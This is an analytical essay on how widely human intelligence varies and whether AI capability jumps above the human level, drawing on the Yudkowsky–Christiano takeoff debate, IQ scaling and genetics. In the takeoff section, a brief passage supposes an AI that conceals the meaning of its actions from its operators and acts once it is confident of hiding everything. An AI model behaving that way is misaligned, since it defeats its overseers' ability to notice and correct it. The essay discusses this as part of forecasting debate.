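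Barnett gives two versions of the hypothesis. In one, people with equal background knowledge and motivation learn new tasks at roughly equal rates. In the other, most people could learn anything the best people can, if they really tried. A mouse couldn't learn chess however hard it tried, and no person could learn chess in 90 dimensions.

Barnett's second explanation is about people who try hard and still cannot learn calculus. He imagines 100 identical widget-making machines, each with a different random part broken. Some stop, some slow down, some fail occasionally and some work as before, even though their designs are still nearly identical. People likewise have "broken parts", which can be as minor as a tendency to procrastinate. Barnett expects that people without any would learn almost equally well, but he thinks hardly anyone has none. In the earlier example, where people carry 100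 harmful mutations and each reduces ability by 1%, a person with no such mutations would be 2.7 times as able as the average, so the human design may allow for more ability than any living person has.

More than a year later, Barnett moved to a weaker position. He wrote that learning rates are still highly unequal, but that given equal background and motivation, they are much less unequal than performance on learned tasks. Critics suggested the reverse for trades such as plumbing, where experts may be about equally good and differ mainly in how quickly they became expert. A likely explanation is that plumbing, unlike chess, leaves little room for one expert to outperform another.

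Records from educational software offer some support for Barnett. In 2023 Koedinger and colleagues analysed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students. When students were ranked by starting knowledge, one at the 25th percentile needed about 13 attempts to reach 80% accuracy on a typical skill, and one at the 75th needed about 4. When they were ranked by learning rate, the figures were about 8 and 7. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, who all work for an educational technology company, report a similar result in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*.

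The estimated spread in students' learning rates depends on which attempts the researchers include. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, refitted the same statistical model to 26 of the 27 original datasets. The estimated spread typically more than doubled under one way of limiting the data and was several times larger under another, while the spread in starting knowledge stayed about the same. Many tutoring programs move students on once they have mastered a skill, so the fastest learners leave the fewest attempts to analyse.

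Even in the original results, the gap in learning rate between the 25th and 75th percentiles is about a fifth of the typical rate. That can become a large gap in competence over years of study. The comparison also covers only the middle half of students, so it provides little evidence about people like Einstein.

An animal experiment from the 1960s suggests a wider range of learning speeds. The task was to pick the odd one out from a set of objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn it, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best human learners 138. The gap between the children and the best human learners is nearly as large as the gap between the children and the monkeys, but age may account for much of the human gap.

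Barnett also applies the distinction to machines. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had passed the top of the human range in competence. But it needed about 100 million games to reach Lee's level, some 2,000 times the roughly 50,000 he had played in his life.

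## Whether a threshold lies above human ability: the case for and against

Claim C is that capability changes abruptly or in kind somewhere beyond the level of the most capable people. It could be true whether the human range is narrow or wide. Its supporters argue mostly from one precedent, the evolution of humans from apes.

### The step from chimpanzee to human

A human brain has about three times the volume of a chimpanzee's and much the same parts. Yet humans number eight billion, cure infections and have walked on the moon, while the few hundred thousand chimpanzees live much as their ancestors did. If tripling the brain made that difference, a moderate increase in an AI system's scale might put it as far above people as people are above chimpanzees.

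A threefold increase is small by the standards of AI. If neurons correspond roughly to parameters, a model three times as large needs about nine times the training computation. Training computation has recently grown fivefold a year, so an increase of that size takes about 16 months. But developers have tripled the size of their models many times, and no single tripling has had an effect like that of the growth in our ancestors' brains. So even if the precedent is a good one, our ancestors must have been at a special point when their brains grew, and C requires another such point above human ability.

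*Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) discusses what might have been special about the step from chimpanzees to humans. (Paul Christiano is an AI safety researcher, and "takeoff" is the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it.) Yudkowsky's answer is generality. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other humans, and much the same brains later coped with metallurgy and nuclear physics. Evolution adds a few genes at a time, and chimpanzees have only genes that did well at the things chimpanzees do. If a few more genes enabled humans to work in so many new fields at once, some small changes to a mind's design must bring very large gains.

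This is decent evidence that such changes exist, but it doesn't show how many there are or whether any lie above the human level.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope describes and rejects another version of the analogy. In this version, evolution slowly built brains that learn much faster than genes can change, and human capabilities then exploded. AI training might likewise produce something that gains abilities much faster than training can add them, causing a sudden rise called the "sharp left turn". One difficulty is that fast-learning brains existed long before humans. Chimpanzees also learn throughout their lives, but most of what a chimpanzee learns is lost when it dies. Fast learning by itself did not transform the world for tens of millions of years, so the explosion in human capabilities must have had some further cause.

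### Minds that differ in quality

People who expect a change in kind usually cite Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, he distinguishes a mind that does what people do, only faster, from what he calls quality superintelligence, a mind at least as fast as ours and vastly smarter. The writer Vernor Vinge had similarly argued that a dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand years would probably still not have a single human insight. There may also be thoughts that no human mind would reach however long it ran.

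One proposed reason to expect a threshold above human ability is that a better mind could hold more steps in view at once. Psychologists often put the human limit at around four items. Suppose that 1,000 facts bear on a problem, that solving it means noticing that six of them fit together, and that no smaller group gives any sign of progress. There are about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ ways to choose six facts from 1,000, so a person who checked one combination a second would need about 43 million years to check them all. A mind that could take in all 1,000 facts together, and pick out the six as easily as people pick out a friend in a crowd, might solve the problem within hours.

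But people can get around the limit by writing things down and inventing concepts. A mathematician who names a structure with six parts can then treat it as one item and combine it with others. Problems that give no sign of partial progress may also be rare, since most discoveries have come in stages.

The chimpanzee precedent doesn't support this mechanism either. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, notes that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans and apparently beat them at some video games that involve navigating complex mazes. So the number of items a mind can hold probably isn't what set humans apart from chimpanzees.

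Even if the mechanism is real, it may not produce a threshold. Some problems will require holding five items in mind at once, some six and some nine, and a mind whose capacity grew gradually would solve a few more at each step. Such gradual gains would be good evidence for claim B, that much larger AI systems will have abilities outside the human range. Claim C would require a great many important problems to need about the same number of items.

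### How much of the difference is culture

In reply to the precedent, Carl Shulman argues that a threefold difference in brain size, or about 12 SD of human variation, is not small. A smooth relationship between brains and ability might therefore produce a very large difference in ability between the species.

Brain size cannot explain the whole gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans, because its correlation with IQ is only about 0.3. If ability falls by 0.3 SD for each SD of brain size, the average chimpanzee, whose brain is 12 SD smaller than the human average, would be 3.6 SD lower in ability, with an IQ of 46. A correlation measured among living people is unreliable that far outside the human range, but this estimate suggests that something other than brain size accounts for much of the gap.

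Shulman's candidate is accumulated culture. Over thousands of generations, people built up languages, tools and training methods, and a child with human language can learn from the results. People in small, early societies had brains similar to ours but far less to learn from. Larger connected regions generally advanced faster because they had more people to make and copy inventions.

Vinding goes further and argues that the step cannot happen twice. In his account, the two great differences between humans and chimpanzees are symbolic language and technology that each generation improves. Both are steps from zero to one, which a species can take only once. After a species has some physics, for example, it can only make that physics better. The gap also opened mostly between early and modern humans, through a cultural process that took thousands of years. If early humans could have learned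 calculus from a good teacher, most of the difference between a chimpanzee troop and a modern city did not come from a change in brains.

But why did chimpanzees not accumulate culture themselves? *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a forum post that assesses the dispute, considers three explanations:

- culture is not very useful to a species until its general and social skills are good enough (40% likely to be the main reason);
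- culture would have been useful, but natural selection did not directly favour it (45%);
- the skills are too complex for such a species to acquire (15%).

The percentages are rough guesses, as the post says.

The first explanation allows an abrupt change. If a skill passes from one person to the next and each learner copies it correctly with probability $p$, it survives through an average of $1/(1-p)$ people. That is 10 people at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Each improvement in copying therefore preserves much more of what earlier generations learned.

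There is a threshold when learners pass skills to one another. Suppose everyone who knows a skill teaches it to two others. If each pupil succeeds with probability 0.45, each teacher passes the skill to 0.9 people on average and it dies out, but at 0.55 the average is 1.1 and the skill spreads. A small improvement in learning could therefore turn a species without lasting traditions into one that accumulates them, which fits human history rather well.

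It fits C much less well. Humans are already past that point, and beyond it better copying makes culture grow faster, but there is no second critical value. AI systems also start past it, because they learn from what people have written and developers can copy a trained system exactly. So the more culture explains the chimpanzee precedent, the less reason that precedent gives to expect another jump.

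### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano replies in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that natural selection was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture, so simple improvements in those abilities could go unmade for millions of years. When circumstances changed and the abilities became advantageous, evolution could improve them very quickly. Evolution also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a great deal.

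Technology often improves quickly on measures that developers have neglected and slowly on those they have worked on for years. A car maker that has never cared about noise might halve it in one model year, while one that has worked on fuel economy for decades improves it by a few per cent at a time. AI developers care about usefulness from the start, so if some simple change makes a system far more general, they should find it early, while the rest of the system is still weak. Usefulness should then improve fairly steadily.

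Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance because it gives a reason why AI might develop differently from apes but does not derive the shape of AI's progress curve. He says its proponents then assume smooth progress by default, without defending it. He concedes that the curve should look at least somewhat different when developers are aiming for generality. This does not undermine his main point that evolution, whatever it was selecting for, found a small change that opened many fields at once, so such changes exist.

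Christiano's reply also assumes that developers will not miss simple improvements for long. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* puts only a 30% probability on people continually pursuing every simple and powerful change to their AIs. For example, researchers dismissed neural networks, the basis of nearly all current AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also choose a training objective and let an automatic process adjust a network's parameters, rather than designing its inner workings themselves. If the objective only loosely matches what they want, that process can leave a useful ability undeveloped, just as evolution did.

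The post adds that growth in computation may either smooth out the effects of new ideas or magnify them. If computation can substitute for insight, its steady growth keeps capability improving between insights. If insights are more useful when more computation is available, a late discovery produces a bigger jump than an early one. For example, an idea might halve the computation needed for a small training run but cut the computation needed for a very large one by 90%. The post suggests that the second possibility is more likely for current AI, but with a lot of uncertainty.

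These are good reasons to doubt that progress must be smooth. But a newly discovered method can cause a jump at any level of ability, including well below the human level.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on continuity

Christiano turned his view into an economic forecast. He expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That means growth averaging about 19% a year for four years before any year of 100% growth, compared with about 3% a year recently. He reasons that someone can always build a slightly worse version of a system before anyone builds the system itself, and that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world.

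Yudkowsky objects that a design with 95% of the technology often has less than 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes, for example, were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He also suggests that no company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas reached a tenth of Amazon's value, and that no other primate can drive a car with only ten times the accident rate of a human.

His best example is the nuclear reactor. Each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions, and the multiplication factor $k$ is the average number of further fissions each fission causes. One fission therefore leads to an average of $k^n$ fissions in the $n$th generation after it. After 10,000 generations, that average is about 0.00005 if $k$ is 0.999 and about 22,000 if $k$ is 1.001. AI that improves AI might have a similar critical point, beyond which each improvement leads to more than one further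 improvement of the same size.

Christiano accepts that AI will feed back into AI research. He expects that at some point it will make the whole field twice as fast, and that the next doubling may take six months and the one after that three. If the first doubling takes a year and each one takes half as long as the last, any number of doublings will take less than two years in total. The continuous progress he describes is therefore extremely fast by ordinary standards. But he rejects the idea that the process begins at full speed. He argues that if one system can transform itself in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could do it in a month, and that system would have transformed itself first.

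The reactor example supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. At a factor of 1.001, the reaction takes 693 generations to double. Reactor generations last tiny fractions of a second, but if one round of AI improvement took a month, 693 rounds would take almost 58 years. A sudden rise requires a factor well above 1 or very short rounds, and crossing the critical point provides neither. Yudkowsky could answer that software can run its rounds quickly. That may be right, but it is a claim about speed, and the critical point could still lie anywhere relative to human ability.

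Some of Yudkowsky's other examples concern the effects of an ability, which can jump even when the ability itself doesn't. An AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean has good reason to do nothing suspicious, since its operators would notice. One that is confident it can hide everything may act. This jump in behaviour matters as much as a jump in ability would to anyone hoping for a warning, but it is weak evidence for C, since a smooth rise in the ability to hide things would also produce it. Conversely, an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes very little, because testing and approval take most of the time.

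Christiano repeatedly pressed Yudkowsky to say what his view predicted. Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, would quickly reach an income of less than $10 million a year and then double it annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or advanced sharply in two. But he said that an AI industry with trillions of dollars invested, and revenues probably in the trillions, sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Spending on AI has since climbed steeply, which fits Christiano's view better. This doesn't settle whether there is a threshold above human ability, because AI could improve steadily until it matched the best people and then jump.

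### Universality

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out any step-by-step computation, given the right program and enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same program. So no computer, however large, can compute anything that a person couldn't compute with enough time.

The physicist David Deutsch makes a similar argument about understanding. He thinks people are "universal explainers", able in principle to grasp any explanation that any mind can grasp. If he is right and chimpanzees are not universal explainers, the step from chimpanzee to human achieved universality, and no further step of that kind is possible. This would explain the precedent, which would then no longer support C.

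Vinding quotes two writers who reach similar conclusions. The economist Robin Hanson says that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already know a good deal about many kinds of minds. The technologist Ramez Naam considers a Matrioshka Brain, a hypothetical computer built around a star, and points out that people can already calculate the limits on its computing power and the delays in messages between several such computers. This is a modest sort of understanding, though, since someone can know the exact speed of a chess program's processor and have no idea why the program gave up a rook.

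The usual reply is that time and memory matter most in practice. A processor can run through two billion cycles a second. A person working through one second of that activity by hand, at one cycle a second, would need 63 years without sleep, and might not understand the result because they had only followed instructions. Defenders of universality suggest that almost anyone could understand a theorem by Terence Tao, one of the leading living mathematicians, if they had a lifetime to spend on it and experts on call. That may be true, but a person who needs a lifetime for each theorem does not have Tao's ability in any sense that matters to mathematics.

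Universality also requires only simple hardware. The computers of the 1950s had it, apart from their limited memory, and so does the chip in a washing machine. They differ from a modern data centre only in speed and storage, but those differences are enough to determine which problems people can solve.

Universality is a fairly good argument against one form of C, in which a larger AI could compute things that people can't compute even in principle, but it is a poor argument against B. The reply about time and memory defends B against it but gives little support to C. If the effort to solve a problem doubles with each added element, a machine a million times faster can handle only about 20 more elements. If the effort grows in proportion to the number of elements, it can handle a million times as many. In both cases, the gain comes steadily as the machine gets faster.

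### Many abilities instead of one

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel question whether there is a single scale of intelligence on which a threshold could lie. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence score of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula might give it a very different score.

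Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. Image classifiers, for example, recognise objects under a huge range of conditions, but researchers can make them fail by changing a picture in ways that people cannot see. People have optical illusions too, and we don't take these as evidence that people lack general intelligence. Bostrom defines superintelligence as intellect that greatly exceeds that of people in virtually every domain of interest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it much more likely that AI will far outdo people in some domains while people remain better in others.

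Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this kind of objection in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence is not a single quantity, that more hardware will not always produce a smarter AI, and that abilities can run into bottlenecks. But they argue that humans outclass chimpanzees by a wide margin even though animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and that a similar gap could open between AI and people.

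This answers the objection as far as gaps are concerned. Thresholds do not require a single scale either. We can observe that water freezes without combining its density, viscosity and heat capacity into one score. Likewise, C can refer to a particular ability or to several that change together.

But it matters whether abilities change together. Imagine 100 abilities, each of which jumps from a score of 0 to 100 at some point as an AI system grows by four orders of magnitude. If the jumps are spread evenly, the average score rises by a steady 25 points for each tenfold increase in scale, and the average shows no threshold. If one underlying capacity controls all 100 abilities, they jump at once. Yudkowsky's core of generality would be such a capacity. The uneven profile that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe is some evidence against it, at least in the AI systems built so far, because their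 abilities have appeared at very different times.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that such a gap "could still open up", and the chimpanzee comparison supports no more than that. A gap between two living species also doesn't show whether ability rose gradually or suddenly. All the intermediate hominids are extinct, and if they were still alive, the difference might look much more gradual.

### What nobody has named

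Nobody has named the control variable, its critical value or the property that would change in a transition above human ability, at least not in a way that others could test.

Yudkowsky comes closest to specifying a threshold. When Christiano asked why a world-ending AI should come out of nowhere, Yudkowsky suggested that it might be the first system that scaled with computation, the first to acquire the real core of generality, or the first to pass the equivalent of a multiplication factor of 1. Current language models already scale with computation, at least in the sense that their loss has fallen smoothly as they have grown. The core of generality is a description of what would be new, but he gives no test for how close a system is to having it. The multiplication factor is a variable with a critical value, but there is no agreed way to measure it in AI, and no reason to expect the critical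 value to lie above the human range rather than, say, at the level of a mediocre programmer.

Christiano called these models "bonkers" and offered to bet against them. The two found little to bet on, because both views were consistent with similar events until very late.

A natural defence of a threshold above human ability is that people should not expect to be able to name the new ability, just as no chimpanzee could have named language as the thing it lacked. A participant in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* says the difference between humans and chimpanzees looks like a yes-or-no matter and the difference between AI and humans less so, but admits they may be failing to see what AI's superiority would consist of. That worry is fair, and it could explain why evidence is missing. However, the defence would work equally well for a threshold just above the best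 people, one a million times higher, or ten in a row, so it gives no reason to believe in any particular one.

Yudkowsky thinks this way of assigning the burden of proof is unfair, because someone could write an opposite version of Christiano's essay that took sudden progress as the default and criticized each argument for smooth progress. He has a point, since neither default is obviously right, but some evidence favors smooth progress. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites AI Impacts research which found that sharp jumps are rare in other technologies, and even the discovery of a neglected big idea rarely produces a jump in the measures people care about.

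The post doubts that AI can fairly be compared with technology in general, because an important resource for AI has been getting exponentially cheaper. It suggests comparing AI with fields that depend on a resource that has similarly become cheap, such as DNA sequencing. Still, if jumps are rare, people who expect one need a reason specific to AI, and the main one they have offered is the chimpanzee precedent.

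### No barrier at the human level, and a transition above it

People in this debate often conflate the claim that nothing stops AI at the human level with the claim that there is a phase transition in capability above that level.

Much of the evidence presented for a threshold above human ability supports only the claim that AI can surpass humans. If humans are only just intelligent enough to build a technological civilisation, as Bostrom and Pace both suggest, it would be a strange coincidence for the human level to be close to the maximum. But this gives no reason to expect a threshold above that level rather than a straight-line rise in ability. The same is true of the limits on brains that AI does not share, such as the size of the skull. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* moves within a few sentences from the claim that AI need not hit a wall near the human range to the claim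 that a qualitative gap could open, though the first lends the second very little support.

Even if Vinding is right that no one can repeat the step into language and cumulative technology, AI might still become far better than people at science by improving on what people already do. He says explicitly that his argument does not justify complacency about the risks of AI.

The history of flight illustrates the difference between exceeding an animal's limit and crossing a physical threshold. A peregrine falcon dives at up to about 390 km/h. Aircraft passed that speed in the 1920s without any abrupt change, because the limits on falcons come from muscle, bone and feathers. The transition came much higher, near the speed of sound, about 1,225 km/h at sea level. There the air can no longer move smoothly out of the way, shock waves form and drag rises steeply. Engineers could not have predicted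 this by studying falcons, but they knew the variable and roughly the critical value long before any aircraft got there, partly because physicists had photographed shock waves around bullets in the 1880s.

If an AI system beats the best people at a task, there was no barrier at the human level on that task, but this is not evidence of a transition above that level.

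## What a bell curve of test scores shows about the size of human differences

The claim that nobody alive is much more than twice as intelligent as the average person depends on treating an IQ of 196 as a quantity of intelligence. Whether that makes sense depends on how test publishers convert answers into an IQ score.

### How publishers make IQ scores

A publisher gives a new test to a sample of people, usually a few thousand, and ranks them by how many questions they answer correctly. It then converts each rank to the score at the same rank on a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15. The person in the middle gets 100. Someone who beats 84% of the sample gets 115, because 84% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1 SD above the mean. Someone who beats 97.7% gets 130.

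IQ scores depend on a person's rank in the sample, regardless of how many more questions they answer correctly than others. Suppose the middle person answers 20 questions correctly on each of two tests, and the person who beats 97.7% of the sample answers 24 on one test and 80 on the other. Both high scores become an IQ of 130. IQ scores therefore form a bell curve almost regardless of how the raw scores are distributed. Raw scores on many tests are already roughly bell-shaped, but that depends partly on how many easy and hard questions the publisher includes. Psychologists have long known about this problem. Thorndike (1927) discusses the "arbitrariness of units" in the opening chapter of a book on measuring intelligence.

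Because each score is a rank within a sample, the average stays at 100 even if everyone improves. The physicist Stephen Hsu (2014) notes in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* that raw scores on some tests rose by as much as 2 standard deviations over about a century. Someone who scores 100 on such a test today would score about 130 by the norms of a hundred years ago.

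A sample of 2,000 people contains about three who score more than 3 SD above the average and probably nobody above 4 SD, so any score that high is an extrapolation. Most tests don't give scores above 160, according to the reference article *IQ classification*. The same article cites a finding that about a quarter of people get a score 10 points different when they take another set of tests. So nobody has measured an IQ of 196, and it's not clear how anyone could.

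### Testing "twice the average"

If we could find the person 6.4 SD above the average, test publishers could report that person's result on several equally legitimate scales. Some IQ tests have used an SD of 24 instead of 15, and the American SAT was designed around a mean of 500 and an SD of 100.

| Scale | 6.4 SD above the average | Ratio to the average | 6.4 SD below the average |
|---|---|---|---|
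| Mean 100, SD 15 | 196 | 1.96 | 4 |
| Mean 100, SD 24 | 254 | 2.54 | −54 |
| Mean 500, SD 100 | 1,140 | 2.28 | −140 |

Every row describes the same person giving the same answers on the test. Only the publisher's choice of numbers differs, and it changes "twice as intelligent" to "two and a half times as intelligent."

The results in the last column are even less plausible. If an IQ of 196 means twice the average intelligence, the least able person, with an IQ of 4, has a twenty-fifth of the average. On the other two scales, the least able person has a negative amount of intelligence.

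The claim could still be true. If ability has a natural scale with a real zero, and the standard deviation on that scale is 15% of the average, then the best person alive has about twice the average amount. But we would need measurements on such a scale to establish the 15%, because IQ scores contain no information about it.

### Rare is different from impossible

The bell-curve argument also treats the most intelligent living person as a boundary. If intelligence is exactly normal, one person in eight billion is expected to be more than about 6.3 SD above the average. (The expected level of the top person is slightly higher, about 6.4 SD.) For one person in 80 billion, the threshold would be about 6.7 SD. Each further tenfold increase in population adds less than 0.4 SD, and it would take around $10^{23}$ people to expect one at 10 SD or above.

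If you toss 100 fair coins, you get 50 heads on average, with an SD of 5. A hundred heads is 10 SD above the average and comes up about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. Yet anyone can lay 100 coins heads up on a table in a couple of minutes. The normal curve describes how often tossing produces each result and doesn't limit how coins can be arranged. Any cap on human ability would therefore have to come from biology, for example from the brain's energy supply.

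Nobody has checked the curve that far out, either. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 272 cm tall. If men average 175 cm with an SD of 7 cm, he was almost 14 SD above average. If height followed a normal curve exactly, we wouldn't expect to find a man that tall even in a population many times larger than everyone who has ever lived. But the reasoning that leads to a normal curve assumes many small causes, and Wadlow's height had one large cause, an overactive pituitary gland. Nobody knows of a single cause that raises intelligence by a comparable amount.

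### Influences that add and influences that multiply

The shape of the curve matters more if the influences on ability multiply together, which makes ability log-normal. The spread $s$ of such a curve is the SD of the natural logarithm of ability, so a person $z$ SD above the median has $e^{sz}$ times the median ability. The table compares three such curves with an additive one whose SD is 10% of the average.

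| Model | 1 SD above | 3 SD above | 6.4 SD above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, SD 10% of the average | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Multiplicative, spread 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Multiplicative, spread 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 25 |
| Multiplicative, spread 1.0 | 2.7 | 20 | 600 |

So the best person alive could have 1.6 times the typical person's ability or 600 times, and all four rows would produce identical IQ scores, because a publisher who ranks people and fits the ranks to a bell curve discards how far apart their abilities are. The bell shape of IQ scores is therefore not evidence for the additive model, since it comes from the publisher's scoring method.

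Genetics seems to offer evidence about the size of human differences from outside the test. Hsu gives several reasons to think that the effects of genes on intelligence mostly add up. The IQs of identical twins raised together correlate at 0.82, compared with 0.47 for full siblings, who share about half of their varying genes, and 0.05 for unrelated children adopted into the same family. If intelligence depended mainly on special combinations of genes, siblings would resemble each other much less than half as closely as twins do, because they would seldom both inherit a whole combination. Cattle breeders also predict milk yield quite well by adding up the separate effects of many genetic variants.

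Hsu also has a theoretical argument. Parents pass on a random half of their genes, which breaks up combinations of variants, so natural selection works mainly on variants that help on their own. And if each of two variants occurs in 10% of people, only 1% of people have both, so even a strong interaction between them explains little of the variation in the population.

All this is fairly good evidence about how genes combine to produce differences in IQ scores, but much weaker evidence against a multiplicative model of ability. If genes multiplied some underlying ability, their effects on its logarithm would add up. Test publishers would still fit the scores to a bell curve, and relatives' scores would show the same pattern of correlations. Hsu's estimates also describe people who grew up in fairly good conditions. In studies that include people who grew up with poverty, malnutrition or little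 schooling, genes explain much less of the variation.

### Hsu's argument for people far beyond any now alive

Hsu estimates that about 10,000 genetic variants account for most of the inherited variation in intelligence. If whether a person has the favourable version of each one is like a coin toss, the number of favourable variants varies between people by roughly the square root of 10,000, so about 100 extra ones raise intelligence by 1 standard deviation (SD). Someone like the mathematician John von Neumann, whom Hsu puts at perhaps 6 SD above the average, would have about 600 extra. Hsu thinks engineers could add thousands more, and he calculates that a person with nearly all the favourable variants would be about 100 SD above the average.

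Random breeding would almost never produce such a person, since the probability falls exponentially with the number of variants. *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, Hsu's popular version in Nautilus, translates the result into an IQ above 1,000, though he admits that it is "not at all clear" that IQ means anything in that range.

The 10,000 is a rough figure. Hsu's group compared the DNA of several thousand people and found that pairs who differed by 1 SD in height or intelligence differed by about 40 additional variants, which is less than the comparison's random error of 50 to 100 variants. Hsu thinks the result at least makes a number much above 10,000 unlikely.

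The 100 SD figure also depends on a simplification. Hsu leaves out how common each variant is, which in effect treats the favourable and unfavourable versions as equally common. Elsewhere in the same paper he argues that the unfavourable versions are mostly rare, and he works through an example in which each has a frequency of 10%. The average person then has 1,000 unfavourable variants out of 10,000, with an SD of about 32. Removing all 1,000 gives an improvement of some 32 SD instead of 100, which is still five times as far above the average as von Neumann.

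Animal and plant breeders have moved populations that far. After more than 100 generations of selection, the highest and lowest strains of maize differed in oil content by about 32 times the original SD. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, and farm chickens lay nearly one a day. According to Nautilus, broiler chickens, which are bred for meat, have more than quadrupled in size since 1957. The broiler example also shows that we can infer little about ratios from a count of SDs. If the SD of the birds' weight was originally 10% of the average, a fourfold increase is 30 SD. A person 30 SD above today's average might likewise be four times as able as the average person, or far more than that.

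In *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), the biologist PZ Myers ridicules the idea of turning every gene for intelligence up to its maximum like a knob. He also complains that nobody knows what an IQ of 1,000 would mean, or even what an IQ of 100 means. A commenter in the MetaFilter thread *Super Intelligent Humans are Coming* suggests that gene variants may involve trade-offs, with one that improves lateral thinking also making a person less attentive to detail. Hsu can partly answer the commenter by pointing to g, which would hardly exist if such trade-offs were common and large. But this answer doesn't cover trade-offs with health, and broiler chickens, which often have leg and heart problems, are a discouraging precedent.

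Numbers strengthen Myers's point about knobs. In Hsu's example, nearly everyone alive has between 900 and 1,100 unfavourable variants, and we can infer little about someone with none from evidence that effects add up within that range. Suppose each variant lowers ability by 0.3% of the average. Someone with 900 is then 1.3 times as able as the average person, and someone with none is 4 times as able. If instead each variant multiplies ability by 0.997, someone with 900 is about 1.35 times as able, which would be very hard to distinguish from 1.3, but someone with none is 20 times as able. Or the gains might stop at 800 variants because some other part of the brain becomes the bottleneck, and studies of living people would hardly show that.

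So Hsu is right that the rarity of very intelligent people doesn't show that greater intelligence is impossible, and breeding experiments make a sizeable improvement plausible. No one knows how large it would be on any absolute scale.

### Wechsler's ratios

Wechsler (1935), in *The Range of Human Capacities*, tried to measure human differences on an absolute scale. He thought psychologists had been so keen to show how much people differ that they had neglected how alike they are, and he argued that there are "definite limits to human variability".

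The psychologist William Stephenson describes Wechsler's method in a review also titled *The Range of Human Capacities*. Wechsler searched the published literature and found about 90 usable sets of measurements, each covering between 200 and nearly 100,000 people. For each set, he imagined 1,000 people ranked in order and divided the second-highest value by the second-lowest. He left out the highest and lowest values because errors and freak cases are most likely there. He avoided standard deviations because he thought hardly any of his data followed a normal curve.

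| Measurement | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Learning a hard substitution code | 3.81 |

Most of the ratios for abilities are between 2 and 3. Taken at face value, they provide the natural scale that IQ lacks. The two people Wechsler compares are each about 2.9 SD from the average, one above and one below. In an additive model, a ratio of 2 to 3 between them means an SD of 11% to 17% of the average, and the best of eight billion people would have 1.7 to 2.1 times the average ability. In a multiplicative model, the best person would have 2.1 to 3.4 times the median. So "about twice the average" is a reasonable guess for abilities such as sorting cards, even though the IQ arithmetic behind it is worthless.

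But some of the ratios have the same defect as that arithmetic. IQ shouldn't be on the list, because it is not a ratio scale. Body temperature shouldn't be either, at least in the units Wechsler must have used. The 1.04 must come from Celsius or Fahrenheit, whose zeros are set by convention, because a 4% difference measured from absolute zero is about 12°C, which would kill people.

Even a count of correct answers, which has an obvious zero, may not be a ratio scale for ability. Stephenson objects that on an intelligence test for applicants to University College London, the second-lowest person in 1,000 scored 50 and the second-highest 400, a ratio of 8. He thinks everything depends on "what one takes to be 'units of amount'". Adding or removing easy questions would change the ratio without changing the applicants' minds. If the examiners had added 100 questions that every applicant could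 answer, the scores would have been 150 and 500, and the ratio 3.3. If they had instead removed 40 questions that both people got right, the scores would have been 10 and 360, and the ratio 36.

This criticism doesn't apply to height or pulse rate, and it applies less to speed at a fixed task than to test scores. It suggests that Wechsler's ratios are least reliable for the abilities people care about most. Stephenson also points out that the ratios grow with the complexity of the ability, from 1.04 for temperature to 3.81 for learning a hard code. Wechsler had no measurements of anything as complex as proving theorems.

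By stopping at the second person in 1,000, Wechsler leaves out about eight million people at the top of today's population, including everyone at the level of Einstein or Magnus Carlsen. That is sensible for studying how much ordinary people differ, but it excludes one of the two people compared in the dispute about the village idiot and Einstein.

The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, also objects to Wechsler's use of the word "capacity". The capacity of a car's boot is the amount of luggage it can hold, but Wechsler uses the word for a person's present ability, which is more like the number of suitcases in the boot now. Wechsler's ratios therefore include differences in practice, motivation and schooling, so they could be larger than the differences in potential. They could also be smaller, if most people in his samples had never tried hard at sorting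 cards.

### Memory for digits

Digit span, the number of digits a person can repeat after hearing them once, is one of the few mental measurements with both a true zero and a natural unit. A typical adult can repeat about seven digits forwards but only four or five backwards. Most can repeat between five and nine forwards, a ratio of 1.8. These figures fit Wechsler's thesis very well.

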